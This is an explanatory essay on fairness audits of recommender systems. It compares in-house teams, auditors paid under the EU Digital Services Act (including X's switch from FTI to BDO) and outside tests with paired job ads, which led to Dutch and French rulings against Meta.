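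The engineers had a much better opinion of their legal teams, which joined at the start and gave clear answers. If a lawyer said no, the engineers knew they could not use the data and why. Fairness teams could also join at the start, but they would find it harder to give clear answers because much of their work has no settled rules.

Even with earlier involvement, a company needs checks both before and after launch. Before launch, engineers can test a recommender only by predicting how people will respond to it, and several engineers said they often found new problems once real users arrived.

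The study is small, and people who care about fairness were probably more likely to volunteer for it. Yan and colleagues did not interview anyone from the fairness or legal teams, who might have described the same disagreements differently. Conditions may also have worsened since 2022. Fortune reported in March 2023 that technology companies looking for savings had cut their AI ethics teams early.

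### When the builders audit their own system

If the team that built a system also audits it, the same assumptions can affect both jobs. Engineers who didn't think about career breaks while designing Ferrywork's search are unlikely to think of comparing parents with other job seekers. Yan and colleagues' engineers began with their own guesses about bias, so an unexpected problem could go unnoticed until users complained. Benbouzid and colleagues found a related weakness in their pilots, where auditors relied heavily on the organisation's own description of what the system should do. They suggest asking developers to write out why they consider the system good enough, so an auditor can challenge each step of their reasoning.

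The builders can also choose a metric that makes the system look fair. The same list of warehouse managers on Ferrywork had an adjusted exposure ratio of 0.75 or 1.12, depending on the baseline. If an unfair search engine has a 20% chance of passing on each of six plausible metrics, and the results are independent, it has a 74% chance of passing on at least one (1 − 0.8⁶). Metrics calculated from the same data usually agree more than independent ones would, which lowers the figure, but the temptation to choose a favorable metric remains. The engineers Yan and colleagues interviewed had plenty of opportunity to do this, but they described adding metrics to find more problems, and the interviews contain no evidence that they did it to hide any.

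Pressure to launch affects even engineers who have found a problem. A delay hurts the team immediately, whereas an unfair ranking mostly harms job seekers. The engineers in the interviews were responsible for keeping their systems running, and they did not see unfairness as the same kind of emergency as an outage. One said the harm from a former employer's platform was not bad enough to give the team an incentive to spend half its time on it.

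Fear of legal liability can keep a company from running an audit, because a written record that the company knew about discrimination could help someone sue it. Yan and colleagues cite earlier studies that found this attitude among lawyers, but their own interviewees mostly described legal teams as helpful. The two findings may be compatible, because these legal teams told engineers which sensitive data to leave out of their models, and if engineers cannot use gender even for testing, they cannot compare women with men.

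Finally, a company can suppress the results. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) reports that Google dismissed researchers from its internal AI team and blocked them from publishing criticism of large language models, which later became central to its products. According to Platformer, Timnit Gebru, who had helped to write the five-stage procedure, was one of those forced out. Facebook reportedly suppressed its researchers' warnings about bias and misinformation. Moving an audit to a separate team does not remove this risk, because none of these people were product engineers checking their own work.

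### What a separate team changes

In 2023 LinkedIn released principles that commit it to using AI in a way that benefits all members fairly, according to *Privacy-Preserving Race/Ethnicity Estimation for Algorithmic Bias Measurement in the U.S* (2024). *Disentangling and Operationalizing AI Fairness at LinkedIn* (Jain, Wu and colleagues, 2023) separates the task of making sure that AI models treat members equally from the task of making the whole product equitable. This distinction gives engineers a definite task, since they can't correct every inequality in the job market by adjusting a model.

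Osoba and colleagues describe how LinkedIn's responsible-AI team keeps its race estimates from product teams to protect privacy. This should also make it harder for a product team to try several racial comparisons and report the best one. LinkedIn wanted a method it could use for many systems, which leaves each product team less room to invent its own. It rejected one alternative partly because analysts would have had to recalibrate it for every system.

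A separate team is therefore likely to reduce the first two risks, shared blind spots and flattering metrics, but it doesn't remove them, because the responsible-AI team still depends on the product team for the scores and for decrypting the final figures. Dividing fairness into two tasks could also leave a gap. For example, Ferrywork's model might treat equally qualified women and men alike while a filter on the same page let recruiters hide anyone with a career break. An auditor who checked only the model would miss the filter, so someone also has to check the product.

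Separate audit teams have other problems. Product teams can ignore them, as most of the engineers in Yan and colleagues' study could, and a new owner can lay them off, as happened at Twitter. Separate teams may also focus on what is easy to measure. In *Outsider Oversight*, Raji and colleagues cite critics who said that Twitter, Facebook and the hiring-software company HireVue focused so much on fairness metrics that they neglected privacy, misinformation and whether the product worked at all.

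### Safeguards and the evidence for them

Each risk calls for a different safeguard.

| Risk | Does a separate in-house team reduce it? | Main safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Shared blind spots | Yes, but staff may share the company's assumptions | Outside replication |
| A flattering metric | Yes, if the team sets the method | Criteria fixed in advance |
| Pressure to launch | Only if it can delay a launch | A reporting line outside the product team |
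| Fear of legal liability | Not much | Criteria fixed in advance, including a commitment to measure |
| Buried results | Not much | A right to publish |

Ferrywork would record the groups, baseline, position weights and limit before anyone calculated a ratio, and its lawyers would agree at the same time to let auditors use the data. The auditor could add metrics later but would have to report them as additions. The evidence for fixing the criteria in advance is indirect. In *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, Raji and colleagues cite international surveys on tax audits, in which a fixed and vetted method was one of the best ways to persuade companies to respect the results. The surveys don't show that such audits find more problems.

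Ferrywork's auditor could take a disagreement to the board if the auditor reported to someone outside the product team. This would help most if the head of product also had to give written reasons for rejecting any advice. *The Fair Lending Model* (2026), an interview study of fairness programmes, asked people in companies whom their fairness team reports to and who is responsible for carrying out its recommendations. A company that cannot answer both questions probably has a team that can only advise. The evidence here comes mainly from cases in which advice went unheeded, and Twitter's experience suggests that no reporting line will protect a team from a hostile chief executive.

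Auditors can also become too close to the people they audit. *Outsider Oversight* cites an analysis of nearly 17,000 supplier audits, in which auditors were more lenient towards sites they had inspected before. Rotating Ferrywork's auditors between products might help, but studies of rotation in finance have had mixed results, because a new auditor has to learn how everything works. Having someone from another product review the conclusions may be enough.

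For outside replication, independent researchers repeat the company's analysis or at least examine how the company did it. The best evidence comes from accounting, where *Outsider Oversight* describes a study in which financial auditors did better work if an American oversight board was allowed to inspect them. But replication works only if the outsiders choose what to look at. An analysis of the accounting firm PwC's factory audits found that the auditors missed several major violations, partly because managers had screened the documents and people the auditors saw. Nobody outside Twitter could recreate its control group from 2016. However, *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023) later compared users' ranked and chronological timelines and found that Twitter amplified Musk's account more than any other.

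A right to publish would prevent a company from hiding a result, but the evidence for it also comes from individual cases. *Can AI be Accountable?* (2025) describes a useful compromise from an outside audit of the hiring company pymetrics, which had 30 days to address any negative findings before the auditors made them public. Ferrywork could give its own auditor the same right in writing, so that the company would have time to fix problems but could not veto the report. An employee who used this right might still worry about losing their job. An outside firm would face similar pressure because it would depend on Ferrywork for its fees.

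## Audits by outside firms the company pays

An outside firm has no stake in the design of the recommender it examines, but a company that hires and pays the firm can still influence most of what it does. Suppose Ferrywork commissions a consultancy to audit its recruiters' search. Five questions determine how independent the audit is:

1. Who picks the auditor? If Ferrywork's managers can change firms whenever they like, they can avoid strict ones.
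2. Who pays? A firm that earns much of its income from Ferrywork, or hopes to sell it other services, has more to lose from a critical report.
3. Who sets the criteria? These include the groups, the baseline, the limit and the meaning of vague words such as "qualified".
4. What may the auditor see? The consultancy might get the full logs, or only a sample that Ferrywork selected.
5. Who may publish the results? If only Ferrywork can, it may publish a flattering summary or nothing.

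A bad answer to one question can make an audit misleading even if the answers to the others are good. Suppose the consultancy has no other business with Ferrywork, sees every log and may publish its whole report, but the contract lets Ferrywork define who is qualified. If Ferrywork chose a definition that excluded many mothers, the consultancy could do honest work and still pass a search that treats women unfairly.

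### What the Digital Services Act asks auditors to check

The yearly audits under Article 37 of the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) check whether a platform complies with the law. They cover duties concerning recommenders and risks to fundamental rights, but they do not measure group fairness as such. They are useful evidence about commissioned audits because platforms published more than 40 of them in the first two rounds.

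The duty applies to platforms and search engines that reach at least 45 million people in the EU each month, about a tenth of the population. These include LinkedIn, TikTok, Temu and Booking.com, and the European Commission added ChatGPT, Roblox and Reddit in August 2026 (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*).

Ferrywork is far too small to be covered, but LinkedIn has four main duties for its recommenders. Article 27 requires a platform to explain the main parameters of its recommenders in plain language and to let users switch easily between any options it offers. Article 38 requires at least one option that does not rely on profiling the user. Article 34 requires a yearly assessment of systemic risks, which according to the European Ombudsman include harm to fundamental rights, elections and minors. Article 35 requires the platform to reduce those risks.

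Non-discrimination is a fundamental right, so a job site's risk assessment should consider whether its search disadvantages older people. But none of these articles sets a maximum gap between groups, and an auditor could approve the assessment without calculating any exposure ratios.

The DSA answers the five questions as follows.

| Question | Rule under the DSA |
|---|---|
| Who picks the auditor? | The platform |
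| Who pays? | The platform, but the fee cannot depend on the result |
| Who sets the criteria? | The auditor, using information from the platform that includes its own benchmarks |
| What may the auditor see? | All relevant data, including data about algorithms |
| Who may publish? | The platform must publish the report within three months of receiving it, but may remove sensitive passages |

On paper, the auditor's access is excellent. The platform has most of its influence through the choice of auditor and, in practice, the criteria.

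### How auditors gather evidence

The first auditors followed ISAE 3000, an international standard for checking claims other than past financial accounts. Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Checkbox*, list five ways of gathering evidence that the standard takes from financial auditing. An auditor of Ferrywork could use all of them:

- Inspection means examining documents, settings or samples of code, such as the site's policy on career breaks.
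- Observation means watching someone carry out a procedure, such as the approval of a new model.
- Inquiry means asking people who know the system, usually managers.
- Confirmation means getting evidence directly from a third party, such as an employer who uses the search.
- Re-performance means repeating a procedure independently, such as recalculating an exposure ratio from the logs.

Solarova and colleagues argue that these methods suit systems that rarely change. If a company's rule requiring two signatures on every large payment works today, it will probably work next month unless someone changes it. Ferrywork's search can change without anyone deciding to change it, because the model retrains every month. An auditor might measure a ratio of 0.85 in March, and by April it could be 0.75. KPMG had this problem at TikTok, where it could not get enough evidence about all the changes to the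 recommenders to tell whether users' choices had worked throughout the audit period.

Under ISAE 3000, though, auditors can rely on more than one check. If Ferrywork calculated its exposure ratio after every retraining, an auditor could recalculate all 12 results and find out what the company did whenever the ratio fell below 0.8. This works only if the company monitors its own system well. According to KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026), none of the large platforms had internal controls on their recommenders in 2025 that were mature enough for auditors to rely on alone.

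Inquiry and inspection also depend on the platform's account of itself, which may be wrong. Solarova and colleagues cite research on TikTok accounts that had never posted a comment. TikTok explained 34% of the videos it showed them with "You commented on similar videos". An auditor who only checked that users could read an explanation would have missed that it was false. Solarova and colleagues therefore want auditors to add simulated users, whose behaviour the auditor controls, and compare what the system shows them.

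### What three rounds of audits found

KPMG has produced the most complete count of the results, but it is also one of the auditors and has an interest in the audits looking effective. For each legal obligation, an auditor can reach a conclusion that is positive, positive with comments, or negative.

| | First round (late 2024) | Second round (late 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 72% | 79% |
| Positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
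| Negative | 11% | 6% |
| Services with a negative overall opinion | 84% | 83% |

The overall opinion barely changed because a single negative conclusion makes it negative, so a platform that complied with 74 of 75 obligations would still fail. The figures for individual obligations are more informative, but they appear to leave out every obligation on which the auditor gave no opinion. The second round also included four services that had not been audited before.

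In the first round, between 13% and 25% of conclusions about recommenders under the various parts of Articles 27 and 38 were negative, and in the second round none were. Most platforms now describe their main parameters and offer an option without profiling. However, KPMG found that many still say too little about how much weight each parameter has. Anyone checking fairness would need to know this, since a small change in a weight can greatly reduce one group of providers' exposure.

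Progress was weaker on systemic risks, where discrimination is most likely to come up. In 2025, auditors gave an unqualified positive conclusion to only 32% of services for identifying their risks and 30% for reducing them. They gave no conclusion on these duties for about a sixth of services.

These figures do not show whether the platforms treated people better. Negative conclusions can become rarer because a platform changed its system, kept better records or hired a more lenient auditor. KPMG attributes the earlier negative conclusions on recommender transparency to insufficient internal controls, so better records may explain part of the improvement.

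The third round covers 2025–2026 and adds commitments on disinformation, according to Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act*. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) described the main themes on 1 December 2026, when some reports were still missing. Child safety dominated. The article also compared how 12 services dealt with age checks, generative AI, scams and the EU's guidelines on minors. Recommenders were not a separate topic, and nothing in the comparison suggests that auditors have begun to measure fairness between groups.

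The platforms' own risk reports give auditors little evidence about recommenders. Liberties and EPD's *DSA Risk Assessment*, a review by two European civil-society groups, calls recommenders the part of systemic risk that is hardest to assess. It found no amplification rates in the reports, no measures of how diverse people's exposure was, and no tests of what a different ranking would have done. In 2021, Twitter published amplification rates from a controlled experiment, so at least some platforms could produce such evidence.

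### Different tests for the same duty

Solarova and colleagues compared four reports from the first round: EY's audits of YouTube, Facebook and Instagram, and KPMG's audit of TikTok. To check whether YouTube met its duty to let users change their recommender options, EY compared recommendations before and after a change of settings. For Facebook and Instagram, EY confirmed only that users could find and change the setting, and its two reports were nearly identical.

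KPMG gave TikTok negative conclusions where it admitted that it lacked evidence. EY gave YouTube a positive conclusion even though it provided no figure for how much the recommendations had changed. If this pattern continued, it would give auditors a reason to be vague rather than candid.

Chapman (2025), in *From Ambiguity to Accountability*, considers the YouTube test the most robust of those he reviewed. The test compares recommendations, which is better than checking that a button exists, but the auditor should also report how much the recommendations differed. Otherwise a setting that changed one video in a hundred could pass.

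The auditors also interpreted the rules on children differently. Platforms may not show ads based on profiling to people they know "with reasonable certainty" to be under 18. For Meta's platforms, the auditors accepted the age that users stated, so a 14-year-old who claimed to be 20 would count as an adult. For YouTube, EY wrote that it had validated the system for telling minors from adults, but it published no error rate, so readers can't judge how accurate the system is. They would have the same problem if a fairness auditor called estimated race labels "reasonably accurate" without giving the errors for each group.

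Solarova and colleagues read only four reports from two firms, and only the public versions. The confidential annexes may contain some of the missing figures. But DSA Observatory's *DSA Audits* found a similar pattern in audits of the rules on influencers' advertising. All eight platforms it compared passed, although their auditors interpreted the duty differently and some tested it more rigorously than others.

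Much of the variation comes from letting platforms define the terms. Users must be able to change their recommender options "directly and easily". Chapman reports that Pinterest took this to include one-click access from the place where it ranks the content, while Snap took it to mean that the tools were available to all users. Both definitions are defensible, but a platform could pass under one and fail under the other.

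Holznagel's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* found that EY's agreement with Meta ruled out opinions on how to interpret the law. In the Facebook audit, EY mostly copied the legal text as its criterion and added Meta's definition where there was one. Holznagel found no case in which EY called a definition inadequate. Campaigners had complained that Facebook's option without profiling did not stay switched on, but EY did not raise this as a problem and had never asked what a real choice would require.

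EY also stated that it gave no assurance on the design, operation or monitoring of YouTube's algorithms, and KPMG and Deloitte made similar statements about TikTok and LinkedIn. A positive audit of LinkedIn is therefore not evidence that its job recommendations are fair.

The reports did reveal some of the platforms' private standards. Facebook, for instance, allows itself 72 hours to deal with a complaint that the law requires it to handle in a "timely" way. Regulators and campaigners can now debate whether that is fast enough.

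### Withheld opinions and X's new auditor

Auditors often gave no opinion on the duties that the Commission was already investigating. In the first round, EY skipped 14 provisions at Facebook and KPMG skipped six at TikTok, including the duties to assess and reduce systemic risks. According to Albert's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, the auditors were following guidance from the European Contact Group, a coalition of large accounting firms. EY, Deloitte and KPMG, all members of the group, carried out 17 of the first 19 audits.

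The consultancy FTI did not follow this guidance when it audited X. The Commission had been investigating X since December 2023, but FTI still gave opinions on the duties under investigation, some of them negative. FTI found that X had not properly assessed how its recommenders, advertising and content moderation affected systemic risks. It also criticised X's policy of leaving some borderline posts up but showing them to fewer people. X had treated the policy only as a way to reduce harm, and FTI thought X should also have considered the harm from leaving the posts up.

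X refused to carry out FTI's recommendations on systemic risks. It argued that the law was unclear and that the Commission might reach a different view. It then hired another firm, BDO, which belongs to the European Contact Group, for the second round. BDO's *X's Digital Services Act (DSA) Report* covers 75 requirements from August 2024 to June 2025:

| Result | Number of requirements |
|---|---|
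| Positive, or positive with comments | 51 |
| No relevant events, so BDO checked only the design of the procedures | 14 |
| No opinion, because of the Commission's investigation | 10 |

The last ten include the duties to assess and reduce systemic risks, on which FTI had given negative opinions. BDO also made X responsible for interpreting the requirements and developing benchmarks. It still gave X a negative overall opinion, but only because of the investigations. In the same round, EY gave no overall opinion on Facebook and Instagram because of the investigations into them, so even the overall opinion depended on which firm did the audit.

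Albert suggests that X chose a firm it could expect to withhold its opinions. The timing is consistent with that but does not prove it, and companies also change auditors for ordinary reasons such as price. Of the 19 services with two rounds of reports, only X and AliExpress changed auditors. Pornhub kept FTI after a bad result, and Scott and Jahangir report that FTI has rated it non-compliant on protecting minors two years in a row. Whatever its reasons, X was able under the DSA to replace an auditor that had criticised its handling of systemic risks with one that gave no opinion on how X assessed or reduced them.

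Even FTI's audit of X, the most critical of the first round, did not measure which groups of creators gained or lost exposure. According to Chapman, FTI lacked the resources to carry out the detailed tests it had planned for X's recommenders. The audit's criticisms mostly concerned missing procedures and records.

### The auditors' case for caution

The auditors' main defence is that the Commission may have evidence they have not seen. BDO writes that it could not get enough documents explaining why the Commission had opened its proceedings or what criteria it was using, so it could not identify all the risks or design adequate tests. An auditor who gave X a positive opinion without that information might mislead the public, and one who gave a negative opinion might accuse X of breaking a rule that the Commission interprets differently.

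Auditors also fear being wrong, which Albert thinks is the unstated reason for their silence. A clear opinion that later conflicted with the Commission's decision could expose them to legal or professional challenge. They can also reasonably say that the law gives them little guidance, since it does not define a "significant" parameter or specify how much evidence is enough. BDO warns that different acceptable benchmarks can produce materially different results.

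Holznagel replies that Article 37 requires auditors to assess compliance and contains no exception for duties under investigation. EY wrote that Meta had cooperated fully. Holznagel also considers disagreement between auditors useful, because competing interpretations help clarify what an unclear law requires.

An auditor that is missing evidence should still run tests, even if it has to qualify its opinion. It could describe what it tested, report the results and add that the Commission may know more, much as an auditor with a small sample of job seekers should report a wide confidence interval. The point about vague criteria is stronger, because an accounting firm has no special authority to decide how large a gap between groups is unfair. If it chose a limit itself, the platform could fairly object that another firm would have chosen differently.

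### Ways to make a paid auditor less dependent

The DSA already bars auditors from charging fees that depend on the audit's result, auditing the same platform for more than ten years in a row, or selling it related services in the 12 months before or after the audit. None of these rules affected X's decision.

| Remedy | What it would change | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| More frequent rotation | Long relationships that make auditors lenient | The company can choose a more lenient successor |
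| Selection by a regulator | The company's power to replace a critic | Few firms have the necessary skills |
| A wider ban on other services | The hope of selling consulting later | The audit fee still comes from the company |
| Common standards | The company's control over the criteria | Rigid rules may not suit every system |
| Legal liability | The lack of consequences for a careless audit | Auditors may withhold more opinions |

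Other EU audit regimes require companies to rotate their auditors, as Albert notes, but X received less scrutiny after it changed auditors. A fixed term might work better than frequent changes. If a platform had to keep its auditor for three years, the auditor could publish a critical report in the first year without risking the next two years' fees.

Having a regulator choose the auditor addresses the problem more directly, and an experiment in another industry supports this approach. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) studied pollution audits of factories in Gujarat, India. Under the existing system, factories chose and paid their auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from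 a central fund and had others recheck some of their readings. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories cut their pollution.

The experiment changed several things at once, so it does not show how much the choice of auditor mattered by itself. The rechecks were also possible because Gujarat had a numerical limit and a physical quantity to measure. An auditor the Commission picked to examine LinkedIn would have no such limit for the exposure of older job seekers.

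A wider ban on selling other services would stop auditors from writing lenient reports to win consulting work later. However, the large accounting firms have so many corporate clients that a strict ban could leave a platform with few qualified auditors to choose from. A ban also would not help with small specialist firms, which may get a large share of their income from a single audit fee.

Common standards would help whichever firm did the audit. Chapman proposes shared definitions of key terms and minimum requirements for data and evidence. For fairness, a standard could require auditors to report exposure for specified groups, with the baseline and confidence interval, and still let the regulator decide how large a gap is acceptable. Solarova and colleagues warn that too much standardisation could produce rules that don't fit different platforms or new designs. That risk is a good reason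 not to prescribe one metric for everyone, but it doesn't justify letting each platform write its own definitions.

Change may be slow. The European Commission opened an evaluation of the Digital Services Act on 4 December 2026 and hopes to finish it by November 2027. Its announcement, *Commission seeks feedback on Digital Services Act*, lists several provisions for review, including complaint systems and codes of conduct, but not the audits.

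Liability is the hardest remedy to design. BDO accepts responsibility for its report only to X, so a user who relied on the report would have little recourse if it were wrong. If users or regulators could sue over careless audits, firms would have a reason to test more. But firms could also give fewer opinions, as they already do in response to legal risk. A better rule might hold auditors liable for positive opinions given without adequate evidence, but protect them if the Commission later rejected an honest, well-documented opinion.

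Meta's settlement with American states in August 2026 shows how a company and public officials can share control of an audit. The settlement concerns teenagers' safety on Instagram and Facebook, not group fairness, which a separate review of Meta's housing ads covers. According to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026), Meta will bring on an independent auditor with extensive access to information. The auditor must report regularly and may take concerns to the states' attorneys general. Swift (2026), in *Independent auditor overseeing US Meta compliance seen as linchpin to deal*, reports that the auditor will work with a bipartisan committee of six attorneys general to decide whether Meta is complying.

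The announcement does not explain how much say the states will have in choosing the auditor. But Meta will not be the only one to hear the auditor's concerns, and the committee would remain even if Meta replaced a critical auditor. The criteria are also more precise than most in the DSA. For example, Meta must respond within six hours to 90% of teenagers' reports of potentially harmful content. An auditor can calculate that percentage without needing Meta to define "timely". The arrangement has no track record yet, because a judge approved the settlement only on 26 August and Meta has six months to change its products, according to PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* (2026).

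No regulator chooses Ferrywork's auditor, but the company could give up some control over the audit by contract. A panel of job seekers and employers could pick the firm for three years and approve the groups, baselines and limits before the firm saw any results. Ferrywork would pay each year's fee in advance. The firm could publish its report 30 days after giving it to the company. If Ferrywork ended the contract early, it would have to publish its reasons and the firm's latest findings.

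## Audits by researchers and campaigners without the company's help

Researchers, journalists and campaigners who want to audit Ferrywork without its cooperation can only use the site as customers do or ask its users to share what they see.

### Four ways to test from outside

| Method | What the auditor controls | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test accounts | Everything an invented user states and does | Whether one trait changes the recommendations | What real people see |
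| Paired ads | Two ads, their audience and their timing | Whether the platform sends similar ads to different groups | Which part of the system is responsible |
| Donated data | Whom to ask | What real people saw | Why they saw it |
| Feed experiments | The order of posts in a real user's feed | How ranking affects people | Whom the company's own ranking favours, unless one group keeps it |

A researcher could audit Ferrywork's daily list by registering pairs of test accounts with the same invented CV, one under the name Emma and the other under Thomas. A script would run the same searches on both accounts at the same time and record the postings each received. The researcher would also need pairs in which both accounts are named Thomas, because even identical accounts can get different lists by chance. If the lists of two Thomas accounts differ by 15%, a 17% difference between Emma and Thomas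 is little evidence that the name affected the list.

A clear difference would show that the site responds to a gender or a name. It wouldn't show how large the gap is for real women, whose careers and clicks differ from Emma's. The cause can also remain uncertain. *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads* (Imana, Korolova and Heidemann, 2021) describes a 2015 study in which Google accounts set to female received fewer ads for high-paying jobs than accounts set to male. The researchers in that study couldn't tell whether Google's algorithm or competition between advertisers was responsible.

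With donated data, researchers don't have to invent user behaviour. Users download their own history from a platform, or install a browser extension that copies what appears on their screens, and send the results to researchers. Researchers collected timelines this way for the 2023 study that found Twitter amplified Elon Musk's account more than any other. But if 500 Ferrywork users donated their lists and the women's lists had fewer management postings, the researchers would still have to work out whether the site had used gender or the women had searched for different jobs. People who already suspect unfair treatment may also be more willing to take part.

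In a feed experiment, a browser extension changes the order of the posts before the user sees them. The researchers assign volunteers to different orders at random, so a later difference between the groups should come from the ranking. The method usually works only in a web browser, which leaves out people who use a platform's phone app.

### What the first large ad tests found

By 2019, journalists had shown that advertisers could use Facebook's settings to exclude people by race, age or gender. It was less clear whether Facebook's delivery algorithm, which decides who in an advertiser's chosen audience sees the ad, could itself cause a disparity. The US Department of Housing and Urban Development was suing Facebook at the time, and the company said the department had no evidence that the algorithm played a role in discrimination.

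In *Discrimination through optimization*, Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues (2019) looked for such evidence by buying hundreds of ads, for more than $8,500 in total. They kept the targeting the same and varied one feature at a time.

The same ad reached an audience that was more than 55% male on a very low budget and less than 45% male on a high one, probably because advertisers compete harder for women and a low-budget ad loses more of the auctions to reach them. The ad's content had a much larger effect. Ads about bodybuilding could reach an audience that was over 80% male, and ads about cosmetics could reach one that was over 90% female.

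Ali and colleagues tested whether users' reactions caused the differences in who saw the ads by making stereotypically male and female pictures more than 98% transparent. People saw only a white square, but Facebook still delivered the ads to significantly different audiences. Since viewers couldn't have reacted to pictures they couldn't see, Facebook's software had probably classified the images and predicted who would like them.

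The team then advertised real jobs. In the most extreme cases, ads for work in the lumber industry reached an audience that was 90% male and 72% white, ads for supermarket cashiers reached one that was 85% female, and ads for taxi companies reached one that was 75% Black. Facebook doesn't report the race of an ad's audience, so Ali and colleagues used North Carolina's voter records to target white voters in some regions and Black voters in others. They then inferred each person's race from the region where that person saw the ad. About 10% of the ads went to people outside the chosen regions, whom they could not classify.

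These results showed that the platform contributed to the disparity, but Facebook still had a possible defence. More men than women have experience in the lumber industry, and American employment law allows advertisers to prefer people with genuine qualifications for a job. An algorithm that looked only for relevant experience might have produced some of the gap.

### How paired ads deal with qualifications

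Imana and colleagues designed their test to rule out that defence. They advertised pairs of jobs that required similar skills but were at companies, or in industries, with different proportions of women. The procedure has six steps:

1. Choose two vacancies for the same kind of job in the same area. One should be with an employer whose staff are mostly men, or in an industry that employs mostly men, and the other where women are more common.
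2. Build one audience with known and roughly equal numbers of women and men.
3. Write neutral ads for both jobs, with the same budget and the same objective.
4. Run them at the same time.
5. Compare the share of women among the people who saw each ad, and test whether the difference could be due to chance.
6. Repeat with different audiences.

An auditor who runs ads for pizza delivery and grocery delivery jobs at the same time doesn't need to know how many women were online that day. If more women than men were using Facebook, or if rival advertisers were paying more to reach women, that would affect both ads equally. Differences in qualifications should also cancel out, because anyone who can deliver pizza can probably deliver groceries. But a platform that has learned that pizza drivers are usually men may show the pizza ad to more men.

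LinkedIn didn't report the gender of an ad's audience, so Imana and colleagues adapted the method that Ali and colleagues had used for race. They uploaded the names of male voters from half of North Carolina's counties and female voters from the other half. Anyone who saw the ad in the first set of counties was presumably a man. In some trials they swapped the counties, so that they wouldn't mistake a difference between places for one between genders.

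They ran the ads in February 2021 with a budget of $50 each. For most of the ads, they had the platform look for people likely to click or apply. On Facebook they also tried the "reach" objective, under which the platform tries to show the ad to as many people as possible. The table gives the number of trials with a statistically significant difference.

| Job | Employers | Facebook, applications | Facebook, reach | LinkedIn, applications |
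|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery driver | Domino's (98% of drivers male) and Instacart (over half female) | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Software engineer | Nvidia (19% of staff female) and Netflix (35% of technical staff female) | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Sales associate | A car dealer (industry 17.9% female) and a jeweller (industry 62% female) | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 |

When the ads were set to find likely applicants, Facebook showed the ad from the employer or industry with more women to an audience with a higher share of women in all nine trials. Setting the ads to reach as many people as possible narrowed the gaps but didn't remove them. The remaining gaps matter for deciding who is responsible, because without them Facebook could have argued that it was only giving advertisers the applicants they had asked for.

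The LinkedIn result is favorable to the company but doesn't prove equal delivery. In one trial, women were 233 of the 474 people of known gender who saw the Domino's ad (49.2%) and 232 of the 426 who saw the Instacart ad (54.5%). The z statistic is 1.59, below the usual threshold of 1.96, but the 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from about −1 to 12 percentage points. LinkedIn had also hidden the location of more than 40% of these views, as it does where very few people in a county see an ad. The one significant LinkedIn result is no more conclusive, because it was only just above the threshold and nine independent tests of a perfectly fair system would produce at least one false alarm 37% of the time.

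The design depends on the paired ads being comparable. Women might prefer delivering groceries to delivering pizza, and a platform could then say it was serving their tastes. Imana and colleagues reply that such a preference isn't a qualification, so it may not excuse the platform legally. Paired ads also can't test for envy-freeness, which depends on whether the women who didn't see the Domino's ad would have found it more useful than the ads they got.

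AlgorithmWatch, a campaign group based in Berlin, later reproduced Ali and colleagues' findings with European users. In *Auditing for Racial Discrimination in the Delivery of Education Ads* (2024), Imana, Korolova and Heidemann paired for-profit colleges with public ones and found that Meta, which owns Facebook, showed the for-profit colleges' ads to a larger share of Black users. Researchers have since used paired ads to test one of Meta's fixes.

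### From a campaign's ads to two rulings

In 2022 and 2023, the campaign group Global Witness placed ads for real jobs on Facebook in six countries, including the Netherlands and France. According to MediaLaws' *Impact of Meta's policy changes on gender-based discrimination in its advertising model*, men made up 90.9% of the audience for stereotypically male jobs such as mechanic, and women made up 78.6% of the audience for jobs such as preschool teacher. Prakken d'Oliveira's *Global Witness and Bureau Clara Wichmann file discrimination complaint against Meta* gives more extreme examples from the Dutch complaint: ads for mechanics went to men 96% of the time, and ads for receptionists went to women 97% of the time.

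This is weaker scientific evidence than a paired test, because mechanics and receptionists need different skills. But under equality law, a complainant only has to present enough evidence to create a presumption of discrimination, which the company then has to refute. This rule suits outside auditors because they lack the Meta data that could explain the gap.

Global Witness worked with two women's rights organisations, Bureau Clara Wichmann in the Netherlands and Fondation des Femmes in France, to file four complaints alleging gender discrimination by Meta. The complaints went to human rights and data protection bodies in the two countries, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *EU CSOs file 4 complaints against Meta for alleged gender discrimination*.

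The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights ruled on 18 February 2025 that Meta's Irish subsidiary had indirectly discriminated by gender. The complainants' lawyers, Prakken d'Oliveira, describe the reasoning in *The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights rules that Meta's algorithm engages in prohibited indirect gender discrimination*. Showing job ads counts as a service under Dutch equal treatment law, so Meta must provide it without discriminating. The campaigners' tests created a presumption of discrimination, which Meta failed to refute. Meta also has a duty to investigate how far its algorithm promotes stereotypes and to counteract them, and it had not shown that it did so. A company could therefore lose such a case because it never audited its own system.

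Dotto writes in *Facebook enables gender discrimination in job ads, European human rights body rules* that Meta had acknowledged its algorithm could use gender. The human rights body's ruling isn't legally binding, but a court would have to consider it if someone sued. Meta declined to comment. It had already changed its algorithm for job, housing and credit ads in the United States after lawsuits there, but Global Witness criticised it for not doing the same elsewhere.

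France's Defender of Rights, an independent equality watchdog, reached a similar conclusion on 10 October 2025. It found that Facebook's system treated users differently because of their gender and called this indirect discrimination, according to Reuters' *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm* (2025). NDTV's *Meta Rejects French Rights Watchdog's Ruling Against Algorithm* adds that the watchdog recommended changes and gave Meta three months to report what it had done. Meta said in November that it disagreed and was assessing its options.

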